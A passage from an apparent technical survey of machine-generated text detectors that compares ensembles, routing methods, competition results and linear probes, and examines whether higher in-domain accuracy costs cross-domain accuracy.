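Mobin and Islam set their weights by how confident each detector is in the correct answer. They compute a perplexity *P* from the probabilities that a detector gives to the true labels, so a detector that is always certain and right has a *P* of 1. The weight of detector *i* is

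$$w_i=\frac{1/(P_i-1)}{\sum_j 1/(P_j-1)}$$

With perplexities of 1.05 and 1.20, the two terms are 20 and 5, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

Stacking is more flexible than averaging because a stacked model can give a negative weight to a detector that is consistently wrong and so use its errors as evidence. However, a stacked model needs labelled texts and can overfit them.

### How much averaging can gain

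Suppose *k* detectors have errors with the same variance *s*, and the errors of any two detectors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*², which simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=s\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

| Number of detectors | Variance at *r* = 0.2 | Variance at *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
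| 1 | 1.00*s* | 1.00*s* |
| 2 | 0.60*s* | 0.90*s* |
| 5 | 0.36*s* | 0.84*s* |
| 20 | 0.24*s* | 0.81*s* |

The variance never falls below *rs*, no matter how many detectors are combined. Two detectors with a correlation of 0.2 therefore have a lower variance than any number with a correlation of 0.8.

Five encoders trained on the same texts will likely make highly correlated errors, because they have learned the same accidental features. If they all misclassify the same texts in a new domain, averaging their scores helps little. The formula also leaves out bias, the part of the error that does not average to zero. If each encoder scores human texts from a new domain 0.3 too high on average, the ensemble will too. Adding a detector without this bias would reduce the ensemble's bias.

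If detectors have equal variances and are not perfectly correlated, some weighted average of them has a lower variance than every one of them. This is not always true when their variances differ, although *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) states it for any detectors that use different information and are not perfectly correlated. For example, if two detectors have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, their plain average has a variance of 2.05. Even a weight of 0.1 on the noisier detector raises the variance from 1 to 1.14, so it is best to leave that detector out.

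### Ensembles of unsupervised scores

Ong and Quek (2024), in *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection*, made early use of an ensemble to try to make DetectGPT more accurate when the generator is unknown. They ran DetectGPT with five small scoring models, including GPT-2 and BERT, and combined the results. They tested this on English and German news from three generators, each time leaving the true generator out of the ensemble.

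| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average single scoring model | 0.61 |
| Maximum of the scores | 0.62 |
| Mean or median of the scores | 0.73 |
| Stacked logistic regression | 0.94 |

Taking the mean sometimes made detection worse. On German text by GPT-2, the mean had an AUROC of 0.43, compared with 0.49 for the average single model, because two of the four scoring models had AUROCs below 0.3 and pulled it in the wrong direction. Logistic regression reached 0.93 on the same texts, probably because it could learn to reverse those models' scores. However, it was trained on labelled texts from the generator it was tested on, so its AUROCs are weak evidence of how well it would detect text from unfamiliar generators.

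*MOSAIC* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2024) combines scoring models one token at a time. The paper first shows why a fixed pair of models is risky. With different pairs from the Falcon family, Binoculars' AUROC on RAID's GPT-4 texts ranged from 0.293 to 0.969, with an average of 0.675. The best pair also varied by generator.

Their method replaces one model of the pair with a mixture of several:

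$$q(v\mid x_{<t})=\sum_m \mu_m(x_{<t})\,p_m(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of model *m* and $\mu_m$ is its weight. If two models give a token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture gives it 0.45. At every position, the method chooses the weights that maximize how much information the next token would give about which model produced it. Adding a copy of a model already in the mixture would not increase that information. As in Binoculars, the final score compares how surprising the text is with how surprising a reference model's own choices would be.

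The mixture removes the need to guess which pair of models will work well, but it does not necessarily do better than a good pair. In a 2025 competition on RAID, a version with four Llama and Tower models caught 75.2% of machine-written texts at a 5% false positive rate, and a version with five caught 74.5%. Binoculars with its usual Falcon pair caught 79.0%.

### The simplex-weighted hybrid

Ong and Quek's members all compute the same score, and the members of MOSAIC all supply token probabilities. Kristanto and colleagues instead combine three different kinds of detector, which should have less correlated errors:

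1. A RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on human and machine texts.
2. A curvature score in the style of DetectGPT, with GPT-2 Medium as the scoring model and 20 altered versions of each text. A logistic function converts it to a probability.
3. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, that uses five features of style: vocabulary variety, variation in sentence length, perplexity under a simple word-sequence model, use of common function words, and grammatical complexity.

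The ensemble is a weighted average whose weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers try all 231 combinations of weights in steps of 0.05 and keep the one with the best F1 on validation texts. The chosen weights are usually close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for curvature and 0.15 for style.

On the test set, the hybrid was 94.2% accurate, compared with 89.2% for RoBERTa, the best of its three detectors. A plain average of the three reached 92.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from combining the detectors and one-third from tuning the weights. Kristanto and colleagues also tried stacking with logistic regression, but it had no consistent advantage and sometimes overfitted the validation texts.

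| Generator | RoBERTa | Curvature | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (in the training data) | 90.1% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4 | 87.5% | 85.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Machine text paraphrased by PEGASUS | 73.1% | 75.5% | 87.3% |

The largest gain was on paraphrased text, where the hybrid was 11.8 percentage points more accurate than its better member. These figures are approximate. The test set, as described in the publication, includes no GPT-3.5 texts. The three other rows imply that the hybrid caught about 90.6% of machine texts overall, but the researchers list its recall as 93.1%.

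On 1,000 human texts from arXiv, the hybrid had an FPR of 5.8%, 35% lower than the 8.9% of its RoBERTa member. Most of this reduction depended on the style features, even though the style classifier was by far the least accurate of the three members on its own. Without the style features, the FPR was 8.6%. RoBERTa tended to flag formulaic scientific prose, and the style classifier made that mistake less often.

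The weights were tuned on a validation set of student essays and output from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, whereas the test set contained arXiv papers and output from GPT-4, Claude and PEGASUS. This difference makes the result on new generators more credible. But the human test texts were not from a new domain, because RoBERTa's training data included arXiv texts. The prompts for the machine texts also asked for essays, explanations and stories, while every human test text came from a scientific paper, so some of the accuracy may reflect a difference in genre.

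### Routing texts to experts

An ensemble can route a poem and a physics abstract to different specialist detectors, rather than averaging all its detectors with the same weights for every text. Tripathi, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection*, built such an ensemble, DoGEN, from copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small language model. They fine-tuned ten copies as experts, each on one domain of MAGE, and an eleventh, the gate, to recognise the domain. For each new text, DoGEN runs the experts for the two most likely domains and weights their scores by the gate's probabilities.

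The researchers also combined the same ten experts by averaging and by stacking, and trained a single 32-billion-parameter model on all the domains. The table gives the AUROC on RAID and the mean AUROC over four MAGE domains that were absent from training (CNN news, dialogues, film reviews and biomedical answers).

| Detector | RAID | Unseen MAGE domains, all texts | Unseen MAGE domains, GPT-4 texts only |
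|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten experts | 0.927 | 0.655 | 0.935 |
| Stacked experts | 0.920 | 0.668 | 0.923 |
| Routing (DoGEN) | 0.958 | 0.722 | 0.907 |
| One 32B model | 0.947 | 0.922 | 0.968 |

Routing performed best on RAID, whose domains mostly resemble those in MAGE. On the unseen MAGE domains, the single large model did far better than any ensemble of the small ones. Part of the gap comes from human texts that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, which MAGE labels as machine-written, a label Tripathi and colleagues consider misleading. When the only machine texts were unaltered ones from GPT-4, all three ensembles did much better, but the large model still did best.

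In that last comparison, plain averaging also beat routing. The difference came from dialogues, where the average had an AUROC of 0.916 and DoGEN had 0.733. No expert had been trained on dialogue, but the gate still had to select two, and it selected poorly. Averaging all ten makes the result less dependent on any two experts.

Tripathi and colleagues suggest that the gate succeeds on RAID by favouring the experts that generalise best, and they report a correlation between an expert's AUROC and its average weight. The weights they list add up to 1.27, although the gate's probabilities should add up to 1, so this explanation needs better evidence.

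Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, argue that a gate should not choose experts by domain, because the expert from the most similar domain is often not the one that classifies a text correctly. DEER's experts are small networks on top of a single RoBERTa encoder. Each of the five training domains has five experts that learn only from its texts, and six shared experts learn from all the domains. Each domain's own experts and the shared experts together form a pathway.

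DEER trains the gate by reinforcement learning. The reward for trying a pathway is the probability that the pathway assigns to the correct label minus the probability it assigns to the wrong one. DEER then subtracts the average reward of all five pathways. For example, if the pathways assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to the correct label, their rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The average is 0.4, so the gate learns to rate the first two pathways higher and the last two lower. For a new text, DEER combines the outputs of the pathways that the gate rates highest.

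Ma and colleagues trained DEER on five MAGE domains and tested it on five others. Its average F1 was 2.92 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier detector, MGT-Prism, and its accuracy was 2.26 points higher. On the training domains, the lead in F1 was 1.28 points. They also replaced the learned gate with simpler choices:

| Version | Mean F1 on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without experts | 79.9% |
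| Experts, pathway chosen by a domain classifier | 84.1% |
| Experts, pathway chosen at random | 84.2% |
| DEER with its learned gate | 85.7% |

With random routing, DEER kept about three-quarters of its gain over plain RoBERTa, so most of the benefit came from training with separate and shared experts. The learned gate added 1.5 points. A domain classifier, the kind of gate DoGEN uses, did no better than random routing. DEER remained weak on short texts, with an F1 of 72.6% on ROCStories.

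### Results from the COLING 2025 competitions

Researchers who build an ensemble usually test it themselves. At two COLING competitions in January 2025, the organisers scored every entry on the same hidden labels. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that used RAID. The test articles were new, but their domains and generators all appeared in the training data. The best entry was a single small encoder, a compressed version of RoBERTa, which caught 99.4% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate.

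The best ensemble of trained detectors, ALERT, caught 91.8% of AI-written texts. *BBN-U.Oregon's ALERT system at GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Kandula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system joins the vectors of two contrastively trained style encoders and passes them to one classifier. The encoders differ in how texts by other authors are selected as negative examples during training. The better encoder alone caught 89.3%, so adding the other gained 2.5 points. On texts altered to evade detection, the gain was 3.8 points, from 78.8% to 82.6%.

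These averages combine large gains on some kinds of text with large losses on others. In the organisers' results, adding the second encoder raised recall from 82.8% to 98.3% on recipes and from 64.9% to 78.3% on poetry, but lowered it from 87.2% to 75.7% on Reddit posts. In Kandula and colleagues' own tests on abstracts by Cohere, one encoder caught 82.3%, the other 10.3% and the ensemble 64.7%, so the ensemble did worse than the better encoder alone.

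Mobin and Islam's entry, an ensemble of encoders all fine-tuned on the same sample of RAID, shows that similar detectors add little to each other.

| Members | Unaltered texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| RoBERTa and a RoBERTa first trained to detect GPT-2 | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| Both of these and BERT | 82.5% | 74.9% |

The second encoder added 1.3 points on unaltered texts, and the third added nothing. On altered texts, each additional detector made the ensemble worse, so weighting by confidence did not stop the weaker detectors from lowering the ensemble's performance below that of the best detector alone.

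The near-perfect scores of the best single encoders also call for some caution. Dugan and colleagues found that every machine-written recipe in RAID had numbered steps, while no human-written recipe did. When they removed the most obvious clues of this kind, a RoBERTa encoder's score fell from 92.7% to 89.7%.

The other competition was harder, because most of the test texts came from sources absent from the training data, such as English-exam essays and peer reviews. Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, report that their RoBERTa baseline was 96.2% accurate on validation texts and 74.9% on the test. Among the English entries with a published description, ensembles placed fourth, sixth, seventh and ninth of 36, and all of them beat the baseline. None of the top three was an ensemble. The winner, a single DeBERTa encoder that also learned to predict each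 text's domain during training, had a macro F1 of 83.1%, compared with 80.7% for the sixth-placed ensemble and 73.4% for the baseline. Ensembles can therefore improve on an ordinary encoder in new domains, but better training of a single encoder worked at least as well.

### Gain per unit of computation

An ensemble of separate detectors takes as much work to run as all its members together. The table shows the main gains alongside the extra work. The rows use different tests and measures, so their gains are not directly comparable.

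| Ensemble | Compared with | Gain | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobin and Islam, two encoders | One encoder | 1.3 points of TPR | About twice the work per text |
| Kristanto and colleagues | RoBERTa alone | 5.0 points of accuracy | 20 altered versions of each text, plus 21 scorings by GPT-2 Medium |
| DoGEN | One 1.8B model, on RAID | 3.2 points of TPR | Three times the parameters in use, 25 times the training time |
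| DEER | MGT-Prism, on unseen domains | 2.9 points of F1 | 27 ms per text instead of 13 ms |

DoGEN uses 5.4 billion parameters for each text, about a sixth as many as the 32B model, and its ten experts took 235 hours of GPU time to train, compared with 405 for the 32B model. That saving in compute is worthwhile on domains like those in RAID, but not on the unseen MAGE domains, where the 32B model was much more accurate.

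DEER has many experts but runs quickly because they share an encoder. Ma and colleagues found it faster than Fast-DetectGPT, which took 76 ms per text, and Binoculars, which took 200 ms. The same design also reduces the training needed to add a domain. Training a new set of experts and updating the shared ones changes 13 million parameters, compared with 125 million for retraining RoBERTa, and took 41% less time. Adding a domain still requires labelled texts from it.

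## Whether higher in-domain accuracy costs cross-domain accuracy

Training on labelled texts makes a detector more accurate on the domains they come from, but may make it less accurate on others. M4 gave early evidence of this in 2023. Wang and colleagues trained five detectors on one English domain at a time and tested each on all five domains, keeping the generator the same. Two detectors were fine-tuned encoders, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The other three were simple classifiers with different inputs: counts of characters, words and punctuation; features designed to spot fake news; and the ranks of a text's tokens in a language model's predictions.

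The table gives average accuracy, over five tests on the training domain and 20 on other domains. Davinci-003 is a version of GPT-3.5.

| Detector | ChatGPT, same domain | ChatGPT, other domains | Davinci-003, same domain | Davinci-003, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 97.4% | 72.9% | 98.1% | 56.7% |
| ELECTRA | 97.0% | 83.6% | 94.3% | 64.3% |
| Character and word counts | 97.0% | 69.4% | 95.8% | 66.1% |
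| Fake-news features | 96.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% | 62.0% |
| Token ranks | 95.1% | 86.1% | 87.6% | 70.7% |

On davinci-003's text, RoBERTa was the most accurate detector in-domain and the least accurate on other domains, where it did little better than guessing. The token-rank classifier did the opposite. Simpler detectors than large neural networks can also lose accuracy across domains. On ChatGPT's text, those based on character and word counts lost even more than RoBERTa. ELECTRA lost less than RoBERTa with both generators, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its pretraining on detecting replaced tokens, a task also used to pretrain DeBERTa.

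The loss also depended on the pair of domains. RoBERTa was 95.9% accurate on Reddit answers after training on ChatGPT's arXiv abstracts. It was only 18.3% accurate on Wikipedia after training on WikiHow articles, far worse than guessing, because it flagged about 71% of the human articles as AI-written and only 8% of ChatGPT's.

The averages are not perfectly comparable because the peer-review tests used about three human texts for every machine text with encoder detectors, but equal numbers with the other detectors. Leaving these tests out does not change which detector is best or worst on other domains.

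### Three versions of the trade-off

The idea that detectors trade cross-domain accuracy for in-domain accuracy can mean three things. The mildest is that trained detectors lose more accuracy on a new domain than untrained detectors do. This is almost bound to be true, because an untrained detector has no training domain, so its accuracy changes only because some domains are harder than others.

A stronger version of the claim is that trained detectors are less accurate than an untrained detector on the new domain. Suppose an untrained detector is 85% accurate on one domain and 82% on another. A trained detector that goes from 98% to 90% has the larger drop but is still the better choice on the second domain, while one that goes from 98% to 75% is worse there. Anyone choosing a detector for unfamiliar text should therefore compare accuracy on new domains, regardless of the size of the drop.

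In its strongest form, the trade-off would reverse the ranking across a whole set of detectors, so that those more accurate in-domain would be less accurate elsewhere. If this were a general rule, improving a detector on its training domain would tend to make it less accurate in every other domain, and a near-perfect in-domain score would suggest poor cross-domain accuracy.

M4 only partly supports the strongest version of the claim that higher in-domain accuracy lowers cross-domain accuracy. On davinci-003's text, the best and worst in-domain detectors swapped places, but the three in between kept their order. The results also can't show whether supervised detectors fall below unsupervised ones, because all five detectors were trained on labelled texts. Showing that would require running an unsupervised detector on the same test.

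### Training on RAID, testing elsewhere

Sandhan and colleagues made such a comparison in January 2026. They trained three detectors on RAID, tested them on RAID, CHEAT and M4, and ran Binoculars on the same texts. The first was an ordinary BERT classifier. The second was GAN-BERT, which adds a network that turns random noise into imitation BERT vectors. The detector has to recognise these fakes as well as tell human from machine text. The third was their own contrastive detector, a DeBERTa encoder trained with the InfoNCE loss. The table shows accuracy.

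| Detector | RAID (in-domain) | CHEAT | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive detector | 95.98% | 97.83% | 50.83% |
| GAN-BERT | 95.72% | 83.56% | 76.12% |
| BERT | 95.31% | 76.75% | 66.42% |
| Binoculars (untrained) | 82.81% | 97.41% | 71.35% |

The RAID test has more machine texts than human texts, but this matters little here. With equal numbers of each, as in the other two tests, BERT would have been 93.5% accurate and Binoculars 84.4%.

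BERT's accuracy was 19 percentage points lower on CHEAT than on RAID, and 29 points lower on M4. Training cannot account for the whole fall on M4, because Binoculars, which is untrained, also lost 11 points there. This suggests that M4 is harder than RAID. On CHEAT, however, Binoculars gained 15 points, so the dataset was easier than RAID for an untrained detector but much harder for BERT. Sandhan and colleagues write that every method degraded outside RAID, but both Binoculars and their own detector improved on CHEAT.

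BERT's errors also differed between CHEAT and M4. On CHEAT it detected 99.2% of machine abstracts, slightly more than on RAID, but it also flagged 45.7% of human abstracts as machine-written. On M4 it missed 41% of machine texts and flagged 26% of human ones.

BERT was less accurate than Binoculars on both unfamiliar datasets, M4 and CHEAT. The other two trained detectors each beat Binoculars on one of them. GAN-BERT was 5 points more accurate on M4, but it flagged 21.5% of human texts there as AI-written, compared with 1.8% for Binoculars. The contrastive detector was 0.4 points more accurate than Binoculars on CHEAT and 21 points less accurate on M4.

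The ranking did not reverse consistently. The contrastive detector came first on RAID, first on CHEAT and last on M4. The three trained detectors were within 0.7 points of each other on RAID, too close for their order to mean much, but 25 points apart on M4. Their in-domain accuracy therefore gave almost no indication of which would transfer.

The contrastive detector failed on M4 because it classified nearly everything as human. It caught 4% of machine texts and flagged 1.8% of human ones. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gap between its CHEAT and M4 results to how closely each dataset resembles the training data, RAID. CHEAT consists of academic abstracts, and RAID includes arXiv abstracts, so the encoder had already learned that style. M4's texts are longer than RAID's and contain more digits and a wider range of characters. The researchers describe M4 as a shift from formal sources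 to informal ones such as Reddit.

That explanation is probably incomplete, since RAID also contains Reddit posts. The M4 test would have a wider range of characters if it included M4's Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Urdu texts, but Sandhan and colleagues do not say which languages they tested. Binoculars often misses machine text in several of those languages, which would fit with it catching only 44% of the machine texts in this test. If the test did include those languages, the sharp drop on M4 partly reflects a change of language and is weaker evidence about new domains in English.

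The contrastive detector classifies a text by comparing its vector with the average vector for each class, so it can be adapted to a new generator without retraining the encoder. Sandhan and colleagues recomputed the average for the machine class from 25 texts by a new generator, which helped considerably on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They tested this only on chatbot conversations, so it is unclear whether it would have fixed the detector's poor performance on M4.

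In the same comparison, Fast-DetectGPT's threshold was so strict that it caught only 2% of machine texts on RAID, 9% on CHEAT and none on M4. Its accuracy of 34.63% on RAID is not evidence against unsupervised detection, because results at such a strict threshold cannot show how well the scores separate human and machine texts.

### Swapping HC3 and ELI5

AUROC avoids that problem because it needs no threshold. Baidya and colleagues used it in March 2026 to compare detectors trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, and vice versa. Besides five encoders, they trained a small convolutional network that detects telltale sequences of two to five tokens. They also trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, on their set of about 60 stylistic features. The last row of the table shows plain perplexity under GPT-2 Small. This method involves no training, so its figure for each test set is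 the same in both columns.

| Detector | HC3, trained on HC3 | HC3, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.932 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.958 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.889 | 0.953 | 0.876 |
| XGBoost on stylistic features | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.997 | 0.863 |
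| Convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.998 | 0.830 |
| Perplexity | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.907 |

Every trained detector scored lower across domains, but most of the encoders still beat perplexity. RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT beat it in both directions, while BERT beat it on ELI5 and matched it on HC3. DeBERTa, XGBoost and the convolutional network scored below perplexity. Changing the scoring model used for perplexity changes little. The best of five reached 0.917 on HC3 and 0.931 on ELI5, still below RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilBERT.

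There is no sign of a reversed ranking among the encoders. RoBERTa was the best both in-domain and after the swap, and DeBERTa was the worst both times. A random forest that Baidya and colleagues trained on 22 simpler features also did worse than the encoders in-domain, at 0.977 on HC3, and much worse after the swap, at 0.783 on ELI5. The table does show that detectors with similar, near-perfect in-domain scores can differ widely after the swap. After training on HC3, RoBERTa, XGBoost and the convolutional network all had AUROCs between 0.9994 and 0.9996 on HC3, but 0.974, 0.863 and 0.830 respectively on ELI5.

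Baidya and colleagues call these tests cross-domain and conclude that every family of detectors loses 5 to 30 points of AUROC, but RoBERTa lost only 2.5 and 3.4 points. The domain also changed less than that label suggests, because most of their HC3 pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. The main difference between the collections is the generator, ChatGPT or Mistral-7B, plus any differences in how researchers prepared the texts. The good results after the swap are therefore better evidence about accuracy on new generators than on new domains. In a separate test with HC3's questions, RoBERTa had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.993 against five unfamiliar generators.

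The reported "perplexity inversion" is only the usual tendency of machine text to have lower perplexity than human text. Likelihood-based detectors have always relied on this tendency, so the finding needs less attention than it was given.

### Linear probes

So far, the detectors that fit their training data best have been either whole networks with millions of adjustable weights or classifiers with many features. A linear probe is a much simpler trained detector. It leaves a language model unchanged and learns only how to weight the numbers the model computes internally. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) compared two such probes with 16 other detectors, both in-domain and under four kinds of shift.

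Their main version works as follows:

1. The open model Llama-3-8B processes the text. Each layer of the model produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, called a hidden state.
2. The probe keeps only the hidden states of the last token, because these can draw on everything before it.
3. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training texts vary most and reduces each hidden state to 100 numbers.
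4. For every layer, a logistic regression learns 100 weights that separate machine texts from human ones.
5. The weights, scaled to a length of 1, define a direction. The detector measures how far a new text lies along that direction in each layer and averages the results.

With $h^{(\ell)}$ for the reduced hidden state in layer $\ell$, $v^{(\ell)}$ for the direction and *L* for the number of layers, the score is

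$$s(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}h^{(\ell)}\cdot v^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose a model had two layers and each reduced state had two numbers. If the first layer's weights are 3 and 4, their length is 5, and dividing by it gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with the reduced state (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 in that layer. If it scores 0.5 in the second layer, its final score is the average, 1.25. A higher score means a machine is more likely to have written the text.

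The other version, the concatenated probe, joins the reduced states of all the layers into one vector and trains a single logistic regression on it. It can give some layers more weight than others, which the layer-averaged probe cannot.

Eight of the 16 rival detectors were unsupervised, including log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and three methods that compare a text with a rewritten or corrected version of itself. The other eight were supervised, with a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder as the usual baseline. A few of these, such as OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 text, had already been trained on other data, so their low scores are weak evidence against supervised detection.

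Quaremba and colleagues drew 16 sets of texts from four benchmarks, each set with 1,500 texts for training and 500 for testing. In-domain, the layer-averaged probe equalled or beat the best competing detector on all 16. There was little room to improve on DetectRL's domains, where RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.999 or higher. The probe's largest lead was 0.189, on Wikipedia paragraphs that a person had begun and a model had extended.

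### Domain shift and other kinds of shift

With the four benchmarks, Quaremba and colleagues could change one factor at a time. DetectRL supplied texts from four domains, and RAID supplied texts by four generators. MultiSocial supplied social-media posts in English, German, Russian and Chinese. *TSM-Bench* (2026), which imitates how people use models to edit Wikipedia, supplied four writing tasks: writing a first paragraph, extending a paragraph, summarising, and rewriting in a different style.

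Each detector that needs training was trained on one set and tested on the other three from the same benchmark. The table gives the mean AUROC for each benchmark. "Transferred" means that the training and test sets differed in domain, generator, language or task. Binoculars has one figure because it needs no training.

| What changes | RoBERTa, in-domain | RoBERTa, transferred | Binoculars | Layer-averaged probe, in-domain | Layer-averaged probe, transferred |
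|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (DetectRL) | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Generator (RAID) | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.988 | 0.970 |
| Language (MultiSocial) | 0.860 | 0.764 | 0.753 | 0.939 | 0.895 |
| Writing task (*TSM-Bench*) | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.558 | 0.947 | 0.892 |

Binoculars overtook RoBERTa only when the domain changed, and it was ahead on all four domains. With new generators, RoBERTa kept nearly all of its accuracy and stayed ahead on average, although Binoculars did better on text by Cohere. With new languages, the two performed almost equally. On new writing tasks, RoBERTa did much better, mainly because Binoculars was close to chance. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.493 on extended paragraphs, perhaps because those texts mix human and machine writing.

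RoBERTa's loss was largest across domains (0.147), followed by languages (0.096), tasks (0.066) and generators (0.020). The loss across generators may be smallest because the human texts in the test still resemble those in the training data when only the generator changes. A new domain or language changes both the human and the AI-written texts, so a detector can also go wrong by flagging a kind of human writing absent from its training data, as BERT did with CHEAT's abstracts.

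M4 had shown the same contrast three years earlier. When the generator changed but the domain stayed the same, RoBERTa was the best of the five detectors, averaging 94.7% accuracy on arXiv abstracts and 99.2% on Wikipedia. The token-rank classifier, which had transferred best to new domains, averaged 77.1% and 80.8%. ELECTRA, the better encoder on new domains, averaged 71.7% and 64.4%. Two rows of RoBERTa's Wikipedia results are identical, so one may be a copying error, but the arXiv results support the same conclusion. The detector that transfers best therefore depends on whether the generator or the domain changes, and a cross-generator ranking should not guide the choice of a detector for new domains.

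Other cross-domain comparisons also favour untrained detectors over ordinary trained ones. *WaveDetect* (2026) tested detectors on unfamiliar topics, including medicine and law. RoBERTa and RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, had an average AUROC of about 0.42, worse than guessing. The untrained detector Binoculars stayed fairly accurate on average but lost much of its accuracy on legal texts. The paper's own detector, which uses fluctuations in token probabilities, had the highest average AUROC, 0.956.

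*C-HAT-Bench* (2026) found a similar difference in Chinese. Across five domains, the interquartile range of detectors' results (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) averaged 0.18 for unsupervised detectors and 0.31 for supervised ones. The unsupervised detectors also ranked the domains in much the same order of difficulty whether a model had written the whole text or only helped. The supervised detectors' weakest domain kept changing, which makes their failures harder to predict. However, a wider range does not by itself mean worse overall performance.

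### A counterexample to the trade-off

Quaremba and colleagues' results on DetectRL are the best place to look for a reversed ranking, because changing the domain hurt detection most there. The next table adds three supervised detectors that use the internal states or outputs of Llama-3-8B. TextFluoroscopy trains a nonlinear classifier on the hidden states of one middle layer. BiScope measures how well the model's output at each position predicts the next token and how much it still reflects the previous one, then trains a classifier on these measurements. RepreGuard doesn't train a classifier, but finds the main direction in which the hidden states of human and machine texts differ.

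| Detector | In-domain | Transferred to a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-averaged probe | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Concatenated probe | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| RoBERTa | 1.000 | 0.853 |
| TextFluoroscopy | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| BiScope | 0.988 | 0.873 |
| RepreGuard | 0.951 | 0.604 |
| Binoculars | 0.929 | 0.929 |

Among the detectors in the table other than the probes and RepreGuard, lower in-domain accuracy always went with higher accuracy on new domains. RepreGuard, however, was less accurate than the other trained detectors in-domain and by far the least accurate on new domains. The probes equalled RoBERTa in-domain and beat every other detector in the table on new domains, including Binoculars.

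So higher in-domain accuracy does not always mean lower cross-domain accuracy. The layer-averaged probe's score still dropped more than Binoculars' score, as any trained detector's probably will, but it remained higher. Across all 16 transfer tests, an untrained detector beat the probe only twice. Binoculars scored slightly higher on text by Cohere (0.931 against 0.927), and RAIDAR, which measures how much a language model changes a text when asked to rewrite it, scored higher on Chinese posts (0.915 against 0.870).

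Quaremba and colleagues highlight a gain of 11 AUROC points on unfamiliar text, but this is close to the largest gain in any of the 16 tests. The average gain over the best supervised rival was 5.7 points. Their comparison of transferred detectors also leaves out unsupervised ones. Against Binoculars, an unsupervised detector, the average lead on new domains was 4.5 points.

### Why the probes transfer

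Llama-3-8B is much larger than RoBERTa, but size cannot fully explain why the probes do better, because TextFluoroscopy uses the same Llama model and did only slightly better than RoBERTa on new domains. On new writing tasks, TextFluoroscopy's AUROC was 0.481, compared with 0.892 for the layer-averaged probe. When Quaremba and colleagues replaced Llama-3-8B with a one-billion-parameter version, the probe's in-domain AUROC on the four writing tasks fell by at most 0.034. They did not test the smaller model on transfer, where size might matter more.

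The classifier's simplicity seems to help. Quaremba and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the hidden states of a middle layer and made them progressively more flexible. Each increase in flexibility lowered the AUROC on both familiar and unfamiliar text, so this experiment showed no trade-off between the two. Performance may have dropped because a flexible network needs more training texts to learn the pattern that is built into a linear classifier.

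Accuracy also depends on which hidden states the probe uses. Averaging over all the tokens, instead of using the last one, lowered the layer-averaged probe's AUROC on extended paragraphs by 0.155. Using only the first layer lowered AUROC by more than 0.3 on every writing task, and using only the last layer lowered it by between 0.036 and 0.077. In the transfer tests, the middle layers did best and the final ones declined, which Quaremba and colleagues attribute to later layers becoming more specialised. Averaging over the layers keeps the probe from depending on a single poor layer.

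The two probes also show that a small trade-off can remain. On Chinese posts, the concatenated probe was slightly better than the layer-averaged one in-domain (0.951 against 0.944) but considerably worse after training on other languages (0.804 against 0.870). It failed particularly when trained on Russian and tested on Chinese. It also did worse than TextFluoroscopy on DetectRL's news articles, and Quaremba and colleagues suspect that it relied on features of formal writing. The concatenated probe has more ways to adapt to one training set because it fits all the layers together.

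In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a probe on an unchanged model matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings, which gives some independent support for probes. But the paper argues that supervised detectors mostly measure typicality, meaning how predictable a text is to a language model, and add little to what unsupervised detectors already use. If so, a probe could transfer well because it has learned a better measure of predictability, and it would share unsupervised detectors' false alarms on predictable human writing.

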